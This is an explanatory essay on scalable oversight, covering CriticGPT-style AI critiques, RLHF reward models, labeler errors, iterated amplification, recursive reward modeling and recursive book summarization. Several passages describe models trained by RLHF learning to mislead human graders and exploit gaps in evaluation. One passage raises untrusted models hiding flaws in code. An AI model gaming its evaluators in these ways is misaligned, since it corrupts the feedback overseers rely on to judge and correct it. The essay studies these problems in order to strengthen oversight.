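# AI-written critiques as help for human evaluators, from amplification to CriticGPT

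## Why people who grade AI answers need help

AI-written critiques are comments in which a language model points out specific flaws in an answer, usually one that a language model wrote, to help a person judge it. AI companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pay people called labelers to compare and rate their models' answers, then use the ratings to train the models further. Labelers miss flaws, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to give answers that look right but are wrong. Since 2018, researchers have explored having AI models help with the judging. In one version, a second model, the critic, looks for flaws, and the labeler only has to check what it reports.

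A short piece of code shows the difficulty. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's critic model CriticGPT, print a programming task together with ChatGPT's answer. The task asks for a Python function that opens a file, but only if the file lies inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's function works out the full path of the requested file and checks whether that path starts with the text "/safedir". If it does not, the function raises an error. Most requests come out right:

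| Requested file | Full path | What the function does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | /safedir/report.txt | allows | allow |
| /etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | refuses | refuse |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | refuses | refuse |
| /safedir2/payroll.txt | /safedir2/payroll.txt | allows | refuse |

The flaw is in the last row. "/safedir2" is a different directory, but its files pass the check because its name also begins with "/safedir".

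A labeler in a hurry would probably approve this code, which is tidy and has sensible comments. It also passes the obvious tests, including the use of two dots (`..`) to get out of a directory, which defeats many simpler solutions. To find the flaw, the labeler has to think of a neighbouring directory that nobody mentioned.

Programmers do miss this kind of thing. The task comes from Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, who gave a set of security exercises to 47 people, most of them students. The AI assistant in that study often wrote code that only tested whether the path started with "/safedir", and one participant took such a function and handed it in. Four of the 33 people with the assistant produced a fully secure answer, against four of the 14 without it. Those groups are small, and once Perry and colleagues allowed for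 experience they found no clear effect of the assistant on this exercise. But with or without AI, only five of the 47 people wrote a function that was fully secure and also opened the files it was supposed to open. (A fully secure answer also has to deal with symbolic links, files that merely point to other files.)

CriticGPT's three-sentence comment on the function describes the "starts with" check as insecure, because users could get around it with symbolic links or "by naming directories similarly", and recommends another Python function, `commonpath`, or something more robust. This gives the labeler a specific problem to test for. They can create a directory called "/safedir2", put a file in it and see whether the function opens it. The labeler also needs to check the advice. `commonpath` compares whole directory names, which prevents the "/safedir2" workaround, but on its own it does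 nothing about symbolic links.

### From a rating to a trained model

A wrong approval affects more than the answer being graded, because developers use ratings to train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which followed instructions much better.

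The process starts with a model that can already answer questions to some extent. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a labeler marks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having labelers rank four to nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

People are far too slow to rate every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to predict the labelers' choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B is then a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

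P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a labeler will prefer either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the labelers' recorded choices as closely as possible. Adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores.

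In the last stage, the original model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the score when the model moves far from its starting point, because a model trained too hard on an imperfect score ends up exploiting its flaws. Labelers play no part in this stage, for which Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

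### Errors that do not average out

RLHF works even though labelers make many mistakes. In the InstructGPT project, two labelers agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from differences in taste and some from mistakes.

Labelers' slips are tolerable if they are random, because random errors weaken the signal without reversing it. Suppose that attentive labelers would prefer a correct answer to a flawed one 90% of the time, but that one label in five is a coin toss. The correct answer then wins 82% of the comparisons, and its lead in score shrinks from about 2.2 points to 1.5. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors in their method by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. On most of their Atari games, human feedback did about as well as the same amount of error-free artificial feedback or slightly worse, and often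 did about as well as artificial feedback that used 40% fewer labels. A developer can make up for this loss by hiring people to provide more labels.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also reports that reward models stay close to their normal accuracy on two standard tests when a quarter of their training labels are random.

Now suppose that labelers overlook the "/safedir2" problem and choose the flawed function 80% of the time because it is shorter than the secure one. The reward model fits those choices by scoring the flawed function about 1.4 points higher, and more labels only make the wrong ranking more certain. The reward model also learns to favor whatever features the winning answers share, such as brevity or a simple text check, even on prompts that no labeler has seen. The last stage of training then makes answers with those features more common. The penalty for moving away from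 the starting model slows this down, but it slows good changes too. If the developer then collects fresh comparisons from the new model, labelers with the same blind spot will see more of the kind of code they already misjudge.

Checking whether labelers agree will not expose a flaw that they all miss. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument about labelers who work under shared stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They have not yet tested whether stress shifts ratings, but the argument applies to any bias that labelers share. Real labeling errors also cluster where they do the most harm. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that labelers disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts.

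Not every consistent error is harmful. In the experiments of *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a systematic shift in how labelers used the rating scale did almost no damage. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues' labelers tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, which was not quite what the game scored, and the agent learned better as a result. Consistent errors do harm when labelers reward a feature of the answer that a model can produce without doing the task well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two such features, length and a fluent, confident tone, among the common sources of error in preference data. Agreement with the user's opinions is a third, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out mathematically when training strengthens it.

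The best measurement of this problem comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first observed people checking programs and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. To imitate this, they trained a model by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available. Ten computer science or electronics students then judged programs from before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Their approval rate rose by 14 percentage points after the training, but the share of programs that worked barely changed. The students approved 29.6% of the incorrect programs from before the training and 47.9% of those from after it.

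The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the programs had become harder to read, so the students relied on simple tests, which the model had been trained to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the grader wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

It is fair to object that Wen and colleagues designed the weakness into the reward for the programming task. But they also ran a version in which people answered questions about long texts, and there one of the reward models came from ordinary votes on ChatbotArena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. Approval of wrong answers still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. When they trained on true correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often, so the problem was the score rather than reinforcement learning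 itself. The models were small, and people had only three minutes for a question about a long text. I would not treat the exact percentages as typical of professional labeling, but the increase is hard to dismiss.

Any remedy therefore has to remove errors that labelers share; making labelers faster or making them agree more is not enough. McAleese and colleagues admit that critics might not meet this requirement, since a critic can remove some human biases while adding consistent biases of its own.

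### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the wider problem of giving AI systems correct feedback on work that people cannot easily judge. The term also covers methods for solving the problem. It goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), whose abstract uses the name "scalable supervision". The paper gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, its reward would reflect how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the designers rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The robot can then earn its reward by hiding the mess under a rug.

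In that original version, the user could give the right verdict, and the only obstacle was the time it took to ask. Later writers described a harder problem. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires, in which case more time might not help.

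The experienced code reviewers in the CriticGPT study took a median of about fifty minutes to critique one answer, which is already too slow for large amounts of data, and they still missed many bugs that the AI critics caught. McAleese and colleagues attribute the missed bugs mainly to reviews that were too short, then to gaps in knowledge (of a particular Python library, for instance), and last to the difficulty of the bugs.

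OpenAI has described the problem with more urgency over time. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) says people are "pretty good" at evaluating the models of the day but expects them to struggle later with tasks such as finding every flaw in a large codebase. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) warns that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes are becoming subtler and harder for labelers to spot.

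By 2026 even specialists with an answer key could get the grading wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, along with the physicists' solutions. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and software tools, got 49 of the 50 right. Several more of its answers seemed wrong at first because they did not match the key. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with the model's answer.

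If those first marks had been used as training labels, they would have taught the model to avoid correct answers. The physicists could catch the mistake because each problem had a definite numerical answer, and a mismatch gave them a reason to look again. A labeler who compares two essays, or two programs without a full set of tests, usually gets no such warning. Even the physicists would have missed a case where the model and the expert made the same error, because the two answers would have matched.

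Work on helping the graders began in 2018. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person assisted by copies of that model. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, which uses models trained on easier tasks to help people judge harder ones. In 2021 OpenAI researchers applied related ideas to summaries of whole books. In 2022 they trained models to write critiques of summaries, and in 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT to critique code. OpenAI said then that it was starting to use such critics in its labeling, but as of October 2026 *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no known documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

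## Training assistants to help judge harder work

The two proposals of 2018 came out within a month of each other: iterated amplification, from OpenAI, and recursive reward modeling, mainly from DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company. Both use the work a person does with a model's help to train a more capable model, which can then help with something harder.

### Iterated amplification

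Suppose a person has to answer a question that is too big to work out alone, but has a model that can answer smaller ones. The person can ask copies of the model smaller questions, reading each reply before asking the next, and then write an answer based on the replies. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the person H, the model X, and the person working with several copies of the model Amplifyᴴ(X). They train X to give this team's answers directly, without the intermediate steps. As X improves, the team produces better answers, which X then learns from.

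One of the test tasks shows how the ability builds up. The model sees a table of 64 items, each pointing to an item in the table. The question names a starting item and asks where 40 steps along the pointers lead. H splits the 40 steps into two sets of 20. H asks one copy of X where the first 20 steps lead, asks another copy where 20 more steps lead from there, and gives the second reply as the answer.

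At the start of training, X answers at random, and H can manage only two or three steps by looking them up in the table. X learns to make these short jumps. H can then combine them into jumps of four to seven steps, X learns those too, and three more doublings reach 63 steps. H splits the question only to produce training answers, so X may learn a quicker way to reach them.

If H had to take part in every training example, the method would cost far too much of a person's time. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H′, to imitate H, and run four processes in parallel:

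1. H and copies of X answer a sample of questions, and the system records each subquestion, each reply and the final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict H's decisions: which subquestion to ask next and what to answer at the end.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with copies of X.
4. X trains on the questions and answers from step 3.

H′ needs relatively few examples, since it only has to learn how H splits questions and combines replies. But H has to keep supplying new examples during training, because X's replies are nonsense at first and mostly right later, and H′ has to learn how H deals with both.

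Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, with a hand-coded program in the role of H:

| Task | What the model has to find | Examples of decomposition used |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | where a given number of steps through a table of 64 pointers leads | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another | 6,000 |
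| Union find | the label of the cluster that contains a given point, in a network of 64 points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | the sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks | 10,000 |

Training a comparison model directly on the correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification solved all five tasks without using those answers, and learned at worst somewhat more slowly.

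The tens of millions of examples are solutions to whole problems, while the thousands only show how to split a problem and combine the replies. X still trained on a very large number of answers, but H′ and the copies of X generated them. The method saves the expert's time but uses more computing power. Producing one answer takes between three and ten calls to both models, and X trains on each answer about ten times, so generating the data takes about as much computation as learning from it, which roughly doubles the total per question.

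Mistakes passed from one level to the next. If X gets 20 steps right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, then H and X together get 40 steps right only 96% of the time, because they need two correct replies in a row. Christiano and colleagues saw this pattern in their accuracy curves. The program standing in for H could catch some bad replies. In the shortest-path task, for example, it returned a question mark instead of an answer when a copy of X named a first stop that was not next to the starting point. A person might do the same with a reply that makes no sense, but errors in answers to real questions are seldom so easy to check for.

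### Can people split up real tasks?

Iterated amplification depends on a person to break hard tasks into easier ones, but the experiments used toy problems and a program that could split each one correctly. No such program exists for economic policy. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the team had not yet used an actual human because this "introduces complications". Christiano and colleagues also state that their results have no bearing on whether people can break down interesting real tasks, or on whether a model could learn such messy breakdowns.

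Christiano and colleagues argue that people could manage it because the team of H and several copies of X does not have to be efficient. If ten copies do 10% better than one, the team's answers are still worth learning from. The copies can also work one after another, which suits tasks that are hard to divide among people working at the same time, and the team avoids office politics. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person comparing two designs for a city's public transport. The person asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, then splits each question again, down to waiting times on particular routes and the disruption from construction. Weighing cost against convenience takes a value judgment, and X is supposed to learn such judgments from how the person combines the replies.

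Breaking a task into parts can also leave something out. OpenAI gives the example of defending a computer network, which a person might split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. Someone who forgot the interactions would get good answers about the servers and routers but a poor answer overall.

Ought, a research organization that studied this kind of divided reasoning, ran into the same problem with real people in *Evaluating arguments one step at a time* (2020). Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and made one true or false claim about each. They supported each claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Other participants then judged one step each, without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. A claim passed only if participants judged every step sound.

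People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. The step-by-step judgments were somewhat informative. With the best settings, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and another reasonable choice lowered accuracy to 55%. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method "brittle".

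Under a middle setting in Ought's experiment, nine false claims were accepted, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points covered the film's politics and Ebert's excitement that it was spreading despite the ban, but none connected the two. He was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the missing connection because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and no quotation could show that something was absent. A one-sentence written objection would have been enough, and Ought recommended allowing experts to object in their own words.

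In more recent research, language models split up the problem themselves, with no person involved. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved that every computable problem can be split into nested calls to a model, each of which needs exponentially less text in its context than a single attempt would. The proof shows that a breakdown exists but doesn't provide one that a person could think of or follow, because it works by imitating a computer one step at a time, and the calls may have to nest exponentially deep. Each call also still needs the relevant part of the input in its context.

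In practice the results are mixed. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports on models that split up long inputs and hand the pieces to further model calls. The models often recovered from a bad first split, but that split still affected how well they did. *DAR* (2026) used a similar setup on tasks that involve applying written rules. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had to delegate instead of solving the problems in one go, it fell from 86% to 13% on a task called Airline and from 69% to 11% on one that asks for a number. On a yes-or-no version it barely changed, and another model, Qwen3-Coder, gained 11 percentage points. The setup capped the number of calls, so a better one might do much better. Still, GPT-5.1's large drops count against the idea that splitting a task can hardly hurt.

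### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from reward modeling, the same kind of training as RLHF. This training stops working when the person giving feedback cannot judge the results. The task may be too technical, as with writing machine code, or its effects may come too late, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem.

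Their solution is to train a series of AI agents. The first, A₁, learns a task that a person can judge without help. A₁ then helps the person judge the work of A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. The help might be background information, a summary of a large amount of data, or the solution to a small problem that the person has split off from the task. Each helper learns its own task through reward modeling too, so a person has to judge how good the help is.

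Leike and colleagues imagine an agent that writes fantasy novels. Someone would have to read a whole novel to give the agent a single score. Helpers could outline the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace each character's development and assess how well the prose flows. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, though few could write a good novel. In another example, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper. A helper reviews whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper is clear, original and faithful to its results, as scientists already do for one another in peer review.

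The scheme only works if each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task of the agent under evaluation. Otherwise the developers would need an equally capable agent before they could train the new one. Leike and colleagues expect such tasks to exist because they think judging a result is usually easier than producing it, and they support this assumption with an analogy to complexity theory.

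The person also has to cover everything that matters. If the helpers check a novel's plot, grammar and characters, but nobody checks whether the author agent has copied long passages from existing books, training can push the agent towards copying. A human author usually skips a requirement by accident, but an agent that trains on millions of attempts will tend to find whatever the evaluation leaves out, if that raises its score. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another point out what it omits.

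They leave open whether errors accumulate from one agent to the next. The answer depends on how much of a helper's error gets through. Suppose every round of training adds two percentage points of new error:

| Share of the helper's error that gets through | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ | A₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2% | 3% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| All | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| All, and half as much again | 2% | 5% | 9.5% | 16% | 26% |

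In the first row, the error levels off at 4%. In the last row, it grows too large within a few rounds, as might happen if each new agent learned to exploit what its judge overlooked. Leike and colleagues hope to make the error level off by using several helpers at once or by training agents to look for mistakes. If the error stays within bounds, they argue, one could show that the whole series is trustworthy by an argument like mathematical induction, in which the first agent is sound and each sound agent leads to another.

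The worry grows with each step because the person does less of the judging. Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company whose managers rate the people who report to them, with help from other teams. A chief executive can run such a company without understanding every job. But the comparison assumes that every employee is very competent, and a chief executive also hears from customers and auditors, who do not depend on the managers' reports.

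### How the two methods differ

Vika (2018) announced the DeepMind paper on the forum LessWrong in a post called *New safety research agenda*. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai asked whether the agenda was just part of Paul Christiano's program, since Christiano had already written about applying reward modeling recursively. Leike replied that he was "not entirely sure". While developing the idea, he and his colleagues had understood amplification more narrowly, as training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning. He added that so many methods now seemed to count as amplification that he could not see what was excluded.

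Christiano then defined iterated amplification as any procedure that alternates between making a system more capable, usually by having several copies work on parts of a task, and training a single efficient model on the result. He wrote that recursive reward modeling fits that definition, although Leike's team had arrived at it "mostly independently". So Wei Dai had a point about the general idea. Leike and colleagues had themselves called their method an instance of amplification in the paper.

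The two papers differ in what the person breaks down. Leike and colleagues illustrate amplification with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask for the population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage, then combine the answers. The model learns from this chain of reasoning. With recursive reward modeling, the agent can reach its estimate by any method, and the person breaks down only the task of checking it, perhaps by asking a helper for import figures.

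A model that imitates an expert's reasoning is easier to understand, but its quality depends on how well the expert reasons. An agent trained on judgments of its results can discover methods that the expert would never have thought of, including ways to fool the expert. Imitation can copy a person's mistakes, but it does not search for answers that exploit them. The two methods can be combined, and Christiano and colleagues expected that many real applications of amplification would also involve learning a reward from the team's judgments and training X to maximize it.

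In the same comments, Leike described a version very close to a critic. One agent proposes a plan, and a second agent names the plan's largest weakness. The person decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then judges the plan accordingly. This means the person only has to assess one proposed fault rather than search the whole plan for faults. In a simple pass-or-fail version, the first agent wins if the plan passes and the second wins if it fails. OpenAI's first large experiment with human labelers, however, used a different kind of help.

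### Summarizing whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, about 1,500 words, so it could not read a whole book at once. Labelers could, but reading a book took them more than twelve hours on average, and writing a summary took over an hour more.

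Wu and colleagues used a simple program to cut each book into about 200 passages. A single model summarized every passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Labelers wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries for RLHF. For each task, they read only the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, this text was a page or two of summaries, so labelers could judge a summary of half a novel without reading the novel.

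Each such task took 10 to 15 minutes, while an unaided labeler would need more than 50 times as long to summarize a full book. Wu and colleagues estimate that the time labelers spent on 100,000 of their samples and comparisons would have covered at most 2,000 books.

To test the model, OpenAI's researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, about the average score for a human summary according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). Another 15% or so scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than human summaries, and they often read like lists of events.

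It was nonetheless the first sizable test of this kind of oversight with real people and real texts, and part of it went very well. Wu and colleagues trained one version of the model only to summarize the opening passages of books and to combine those summaries into one. It summarized whole books about as well as versions also trained on the higher levels of summary, so the benefits of feedback on work that people could easily judge had carried over to work that was harder to judge.

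### How an omission reaches the top

A small tree shows where the method is weak. Take a detective novel of 54,000 words, cut into 120 passages of about 450 words. In groups of 12, these give ten group summaries, and the ten together give the summary of the book. (Wu and colleagues combined at most eight summaries at the higher levels, so their system would have added one more layer.)

| Level | Summaries | What a labeler reads to judge one of them |
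|---|---|---|
| Passage | 120 | about 450 words of the novel |
| Group | 10 | 12 passage summaries |
| Book | 1 | 10 group summaries |

In passage 41 a maid dusts a study, chats about the weather and notices that a key is missing from the desk. In passage 115 the detective names the housekeeper as the murderer, because only she could have taken the key. The model summarizes passage 41 as "A maid cleans the study and talks about the weather." A labeler who compares this summary with the 450-word passage will probably approve it, since nothing in the passage suggests that the key is important.

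Passage 41 is in the fourth group, which covers passages 37 to 48. The labeler who judges that group's summary sees twelve passage summaries, none of which mentions a key, so the group summary can look accurate and complete. The labeler at the top reads ten group summaries, the last of which explains the murder with a key that the earlier ones never mention. This labeler may find the ending abrupt but can't discover what went wrong. All three labelers have done their job properly, but the summary of the book is missing the clue the plot depends on.

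Wu and colleagues gave the model summaries of what came before each passage. That helps with later passages but not with passage 41, whose importance only becomes clear 74 passages later. They mention mystery novels as a difficult case for this reason. They also mention slow developments, such as a growing resentment, where each sign is too small to include in a chapter summary.

Outright mistakes also pass up to higher levels, but a labeler there may notice them. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, one character asks for another's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and took the request for a marriage proposal. A labeler higher up could have become suspicious when no engagement followed. The missing key creates no such contradiction in the fourth group, so that group's labeler has no reason for suspicion.

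In practice, summaries of whole books scored well below the model's work on any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that built up from step to step. Labelers complained that the model confused characters and missed the point of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* didn't mention that he had been president.

Errors also made the labels less reliable. Labelers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so the training signal got worse towards the top of the tree. This may be one reason why training on the upper levels brought no improvement and why the last large model in the project was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain that decline and did not rule out a bug in their code. The experiment partly answers the question Leike and colleagues had left open. Errors did accumulate over three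 or four levels, but they did not make the summaries useless.

Some of this happened because Wu and colleagues asked labelers only how well a summary represented the text directly below it. They chose this because the model could not take in more text and the setup was simpler. They would have preferred to ask how well the summary represented the book, with the lower summaries as an aid and the original text available to check anything doubtful. That would have been full recursive reward modeling. A labeler with access to the novel could at least have searched it for the word "key" after reading the strange ending.

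Even then, the labeler would have had to notice that something was wrong and decide where to look. The summaries saved labelers many hours of reading, but they did not point out flaws. A useful critique of the detective novel's summary would be "The summary leaves out the missing key in passage 41, which identifies the murderer." The labeler could check this by reading only passages 41 and 115.

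## Why checking a critique should be easier than finding the flaw

That critique would save the labeler work by identifying the passages to read. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's first critique models, contains two puzzles that show how much work a critique can save.

In one example, a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and answers 1,505,629. To check this without help, a person has to redo the addition in all six columns. The critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4 instead of 5, which they can confirm from two columns. The sixth column holds a 5 and a 9, which make 14, and the fifth holds two zeros, so nothing carries into the sixth.

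The other puzzle is a logical formula with nine variables, a to i, each either true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, and a clause holds if at least one of its three parts is true. The model has to choose values that make every clause hold. It makes b, d, g and i true and the rest false. The critique points out that the clause "not g, or f, or a" fails. Since g is true and both f and a are false, all three parts are false, so the answer is wrong whatever the other clauses contain.

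| Puzzle | Finding an answer | Checking the answer without help | Checking the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | add six columns | add six columns | look at two columns |
| Logic | search up to 512 combinations of values | go through the list of clauses | look at one clause |

Saunders and colleagues chose their puzzles because the critiques are easier to check than the answers, so the puzzles illustrate the idea but don't test it. In another of their tasks, a model answers multiple-choice questions about a passage, and a critique saves the evaluator much less work. The sample critique is that the answer to question 2, which asks how many tips the writer gives, should be A. The evaluator can ignore question 1 but still has to read the passage and count the tips.

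### What has to be easier than what

People often defend this kind of oversight by saying that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike and colleagues, whose 2018 scheme relied on this principle, noted an exception for yes-or-no questions. Anyone can answer "yes", but judging whether "yes" is correct may take as much work as working out the answer. They expected the principle to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation. In the logic puzzle, for example, a bare "yes, some combination works" is hard to judge, but a list of nine values is easy to test.

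In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) defends the principle with examples. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

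Leike calls this 77% agreement incredibly high, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Even with 77% agreement, each would reject almost half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed much more often on the highest-rated papers, which both accepted 94% of the time. So a quick evaluation carries some information, mostly about the best work.

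Leike also lists cases where the principle fails. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognizing one in encrypted data. Code from an untrusted model is a more worrying case. If the reviewer does not dare to run it, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a flaw the model has hidden. When buyers cannot evaluate a product, as with dietary supplements, sellers often flood the market with poor ones, and a model trained on bad evaluations has a similar incentive to produce poor work.

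According to Saunders and colleagues, critiques help only if judging the assistant's work is simpler than judging the base task, the one whose answers the labeler is grading. This can be true even where evaluating an answer is no easier than generating it. In the addition example, the labeler can check the whole answer only by redoing the sum, but with the critique they need to check only two columns.

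Someone also has to find the flaw, and a model might not be able to find flaws in its own answers, since it might have avoided any it understood. Saunders and colleagues reply that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding one, just as most people can criticize a weak plot more easily than they can write a good story. They also give a counterexample, in which someone knows how to smile for a photograph but can't explain why another person's smile looks fake.

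A model with that second kind of skill could produce good answers but could not always explain what was wrong with worse ones, so labelers would keep approving some of those during training. Saunders and colleagues conclude that developers should train critics until they can explain flaws at least as well as the answering model can avoid them.

They also describe an advantage critiques might have over plain ratings. If no programmer in the world knows about a common security hole, labelers will mark code that contains it as safe, and a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same. But those labelers might well recognize the hole if someone showed it to them, so a critic trained to write comments that people can confirm could point out a problem that no labeler had ever found alone.

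### The argument from complexity theory

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much computation they take, gives a more exact version of this argument. Saunders and colleagues borrow the idea from the 2018 proposal for debate, in which two models argue and a person picks the winner. They treat the person as a limited computer, whose number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and the model as a computer without limits. They ask which problems this pair can solve if the person trusts only what he or she can check.

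Take the function that should open only files inside "/safedir". Training can draw on a person's judgment in several ways:

1. The person writes the function, and the model learns to imitate it. The model can then solve only the problems that a person can solve, which correspond to the class P.
2. The model writes the function, and the person checks it, perhaps with a fixed set of tests. The model now has to solve problems of the form "there is an answer that passes the check". These correspond to the class NP, and most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P.
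3. The model writes the function, and a critic looks for a file path that the function handles wrongly. The person checks only that path. The answering model now has to solve problems of the form "there is an answer to which no valid critique exists".

The third form is much more demanding because it covers every possible path. An alphabet of 64 characters allows more than 10⁵⁴ paths of 30 characters, and no labeler could test them all. But a single bad path, such as "/safedir2/payroll.txt", is enough to show that the function is faulty. In the theory, the developer first trains the critic with ordinary RLHF, rewarding it whenever a person confirms its critique. The trained critic finds a bad path whenever one exists, so the person can approve a function exactly when the critic finds nothing.

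In symbols, with x for the task, y for the answer and z for a critique, the last two forms are:

∃y: the person accepts y as an answer to x

∃y ∀z: the person rejects z as a critique of y

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In Leike's 2018 game, which has the second form, one agent proposes a plan and another names its largest weakness.

A critique can be wrong, so a third model might learn to criticize critiques. If the critic reports that a certain path gets out of the directory, the third model might point to the line of code that blocks it. The answering model then needs an answer such that, for every critique, there is a rebuttal the person can confirm. Each model added this way adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every", and complexity theorists call the resulting series of problems the polynomial hierarchy.

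Saunders and colleagues place five training methods on it:

| Method | What people do | What the model learns to produce | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | do the task | answers like a person's | 0 |
| Iterative refinement | edit answers | answers that people cannot improve | 0 |
| RLHF | judge answers | answers in which people find no flaws | 1 |
| Two-step debate | judge critiques | answers with no critique that people accept as valid | 2 |
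| Two-step recursive reward modeling | judge critiques, then judge answers with a critic's help | answers in which people find no flaws even with a critic's help | 2 |

Iterative refinement is at the bottom because people have to supply the improvements themselves. Saunders and colleagues are not certain it belongs there, but they expect it to become less useful as models grow more capable. In the last two rows, people do only work they can manage, while the model trains on problems two levels up.

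### Where the analogy fails

In the theory, the person always judges a critique correctly, but real labelers make mistakes. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. Their labelers agreed on which critique was more helpful about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed when comparing answers. This result doesn't support the idea that critiques are easier to check, but it doesn't refute it either, since two people can agree that both critiques are true and still disagree about which is more useful.

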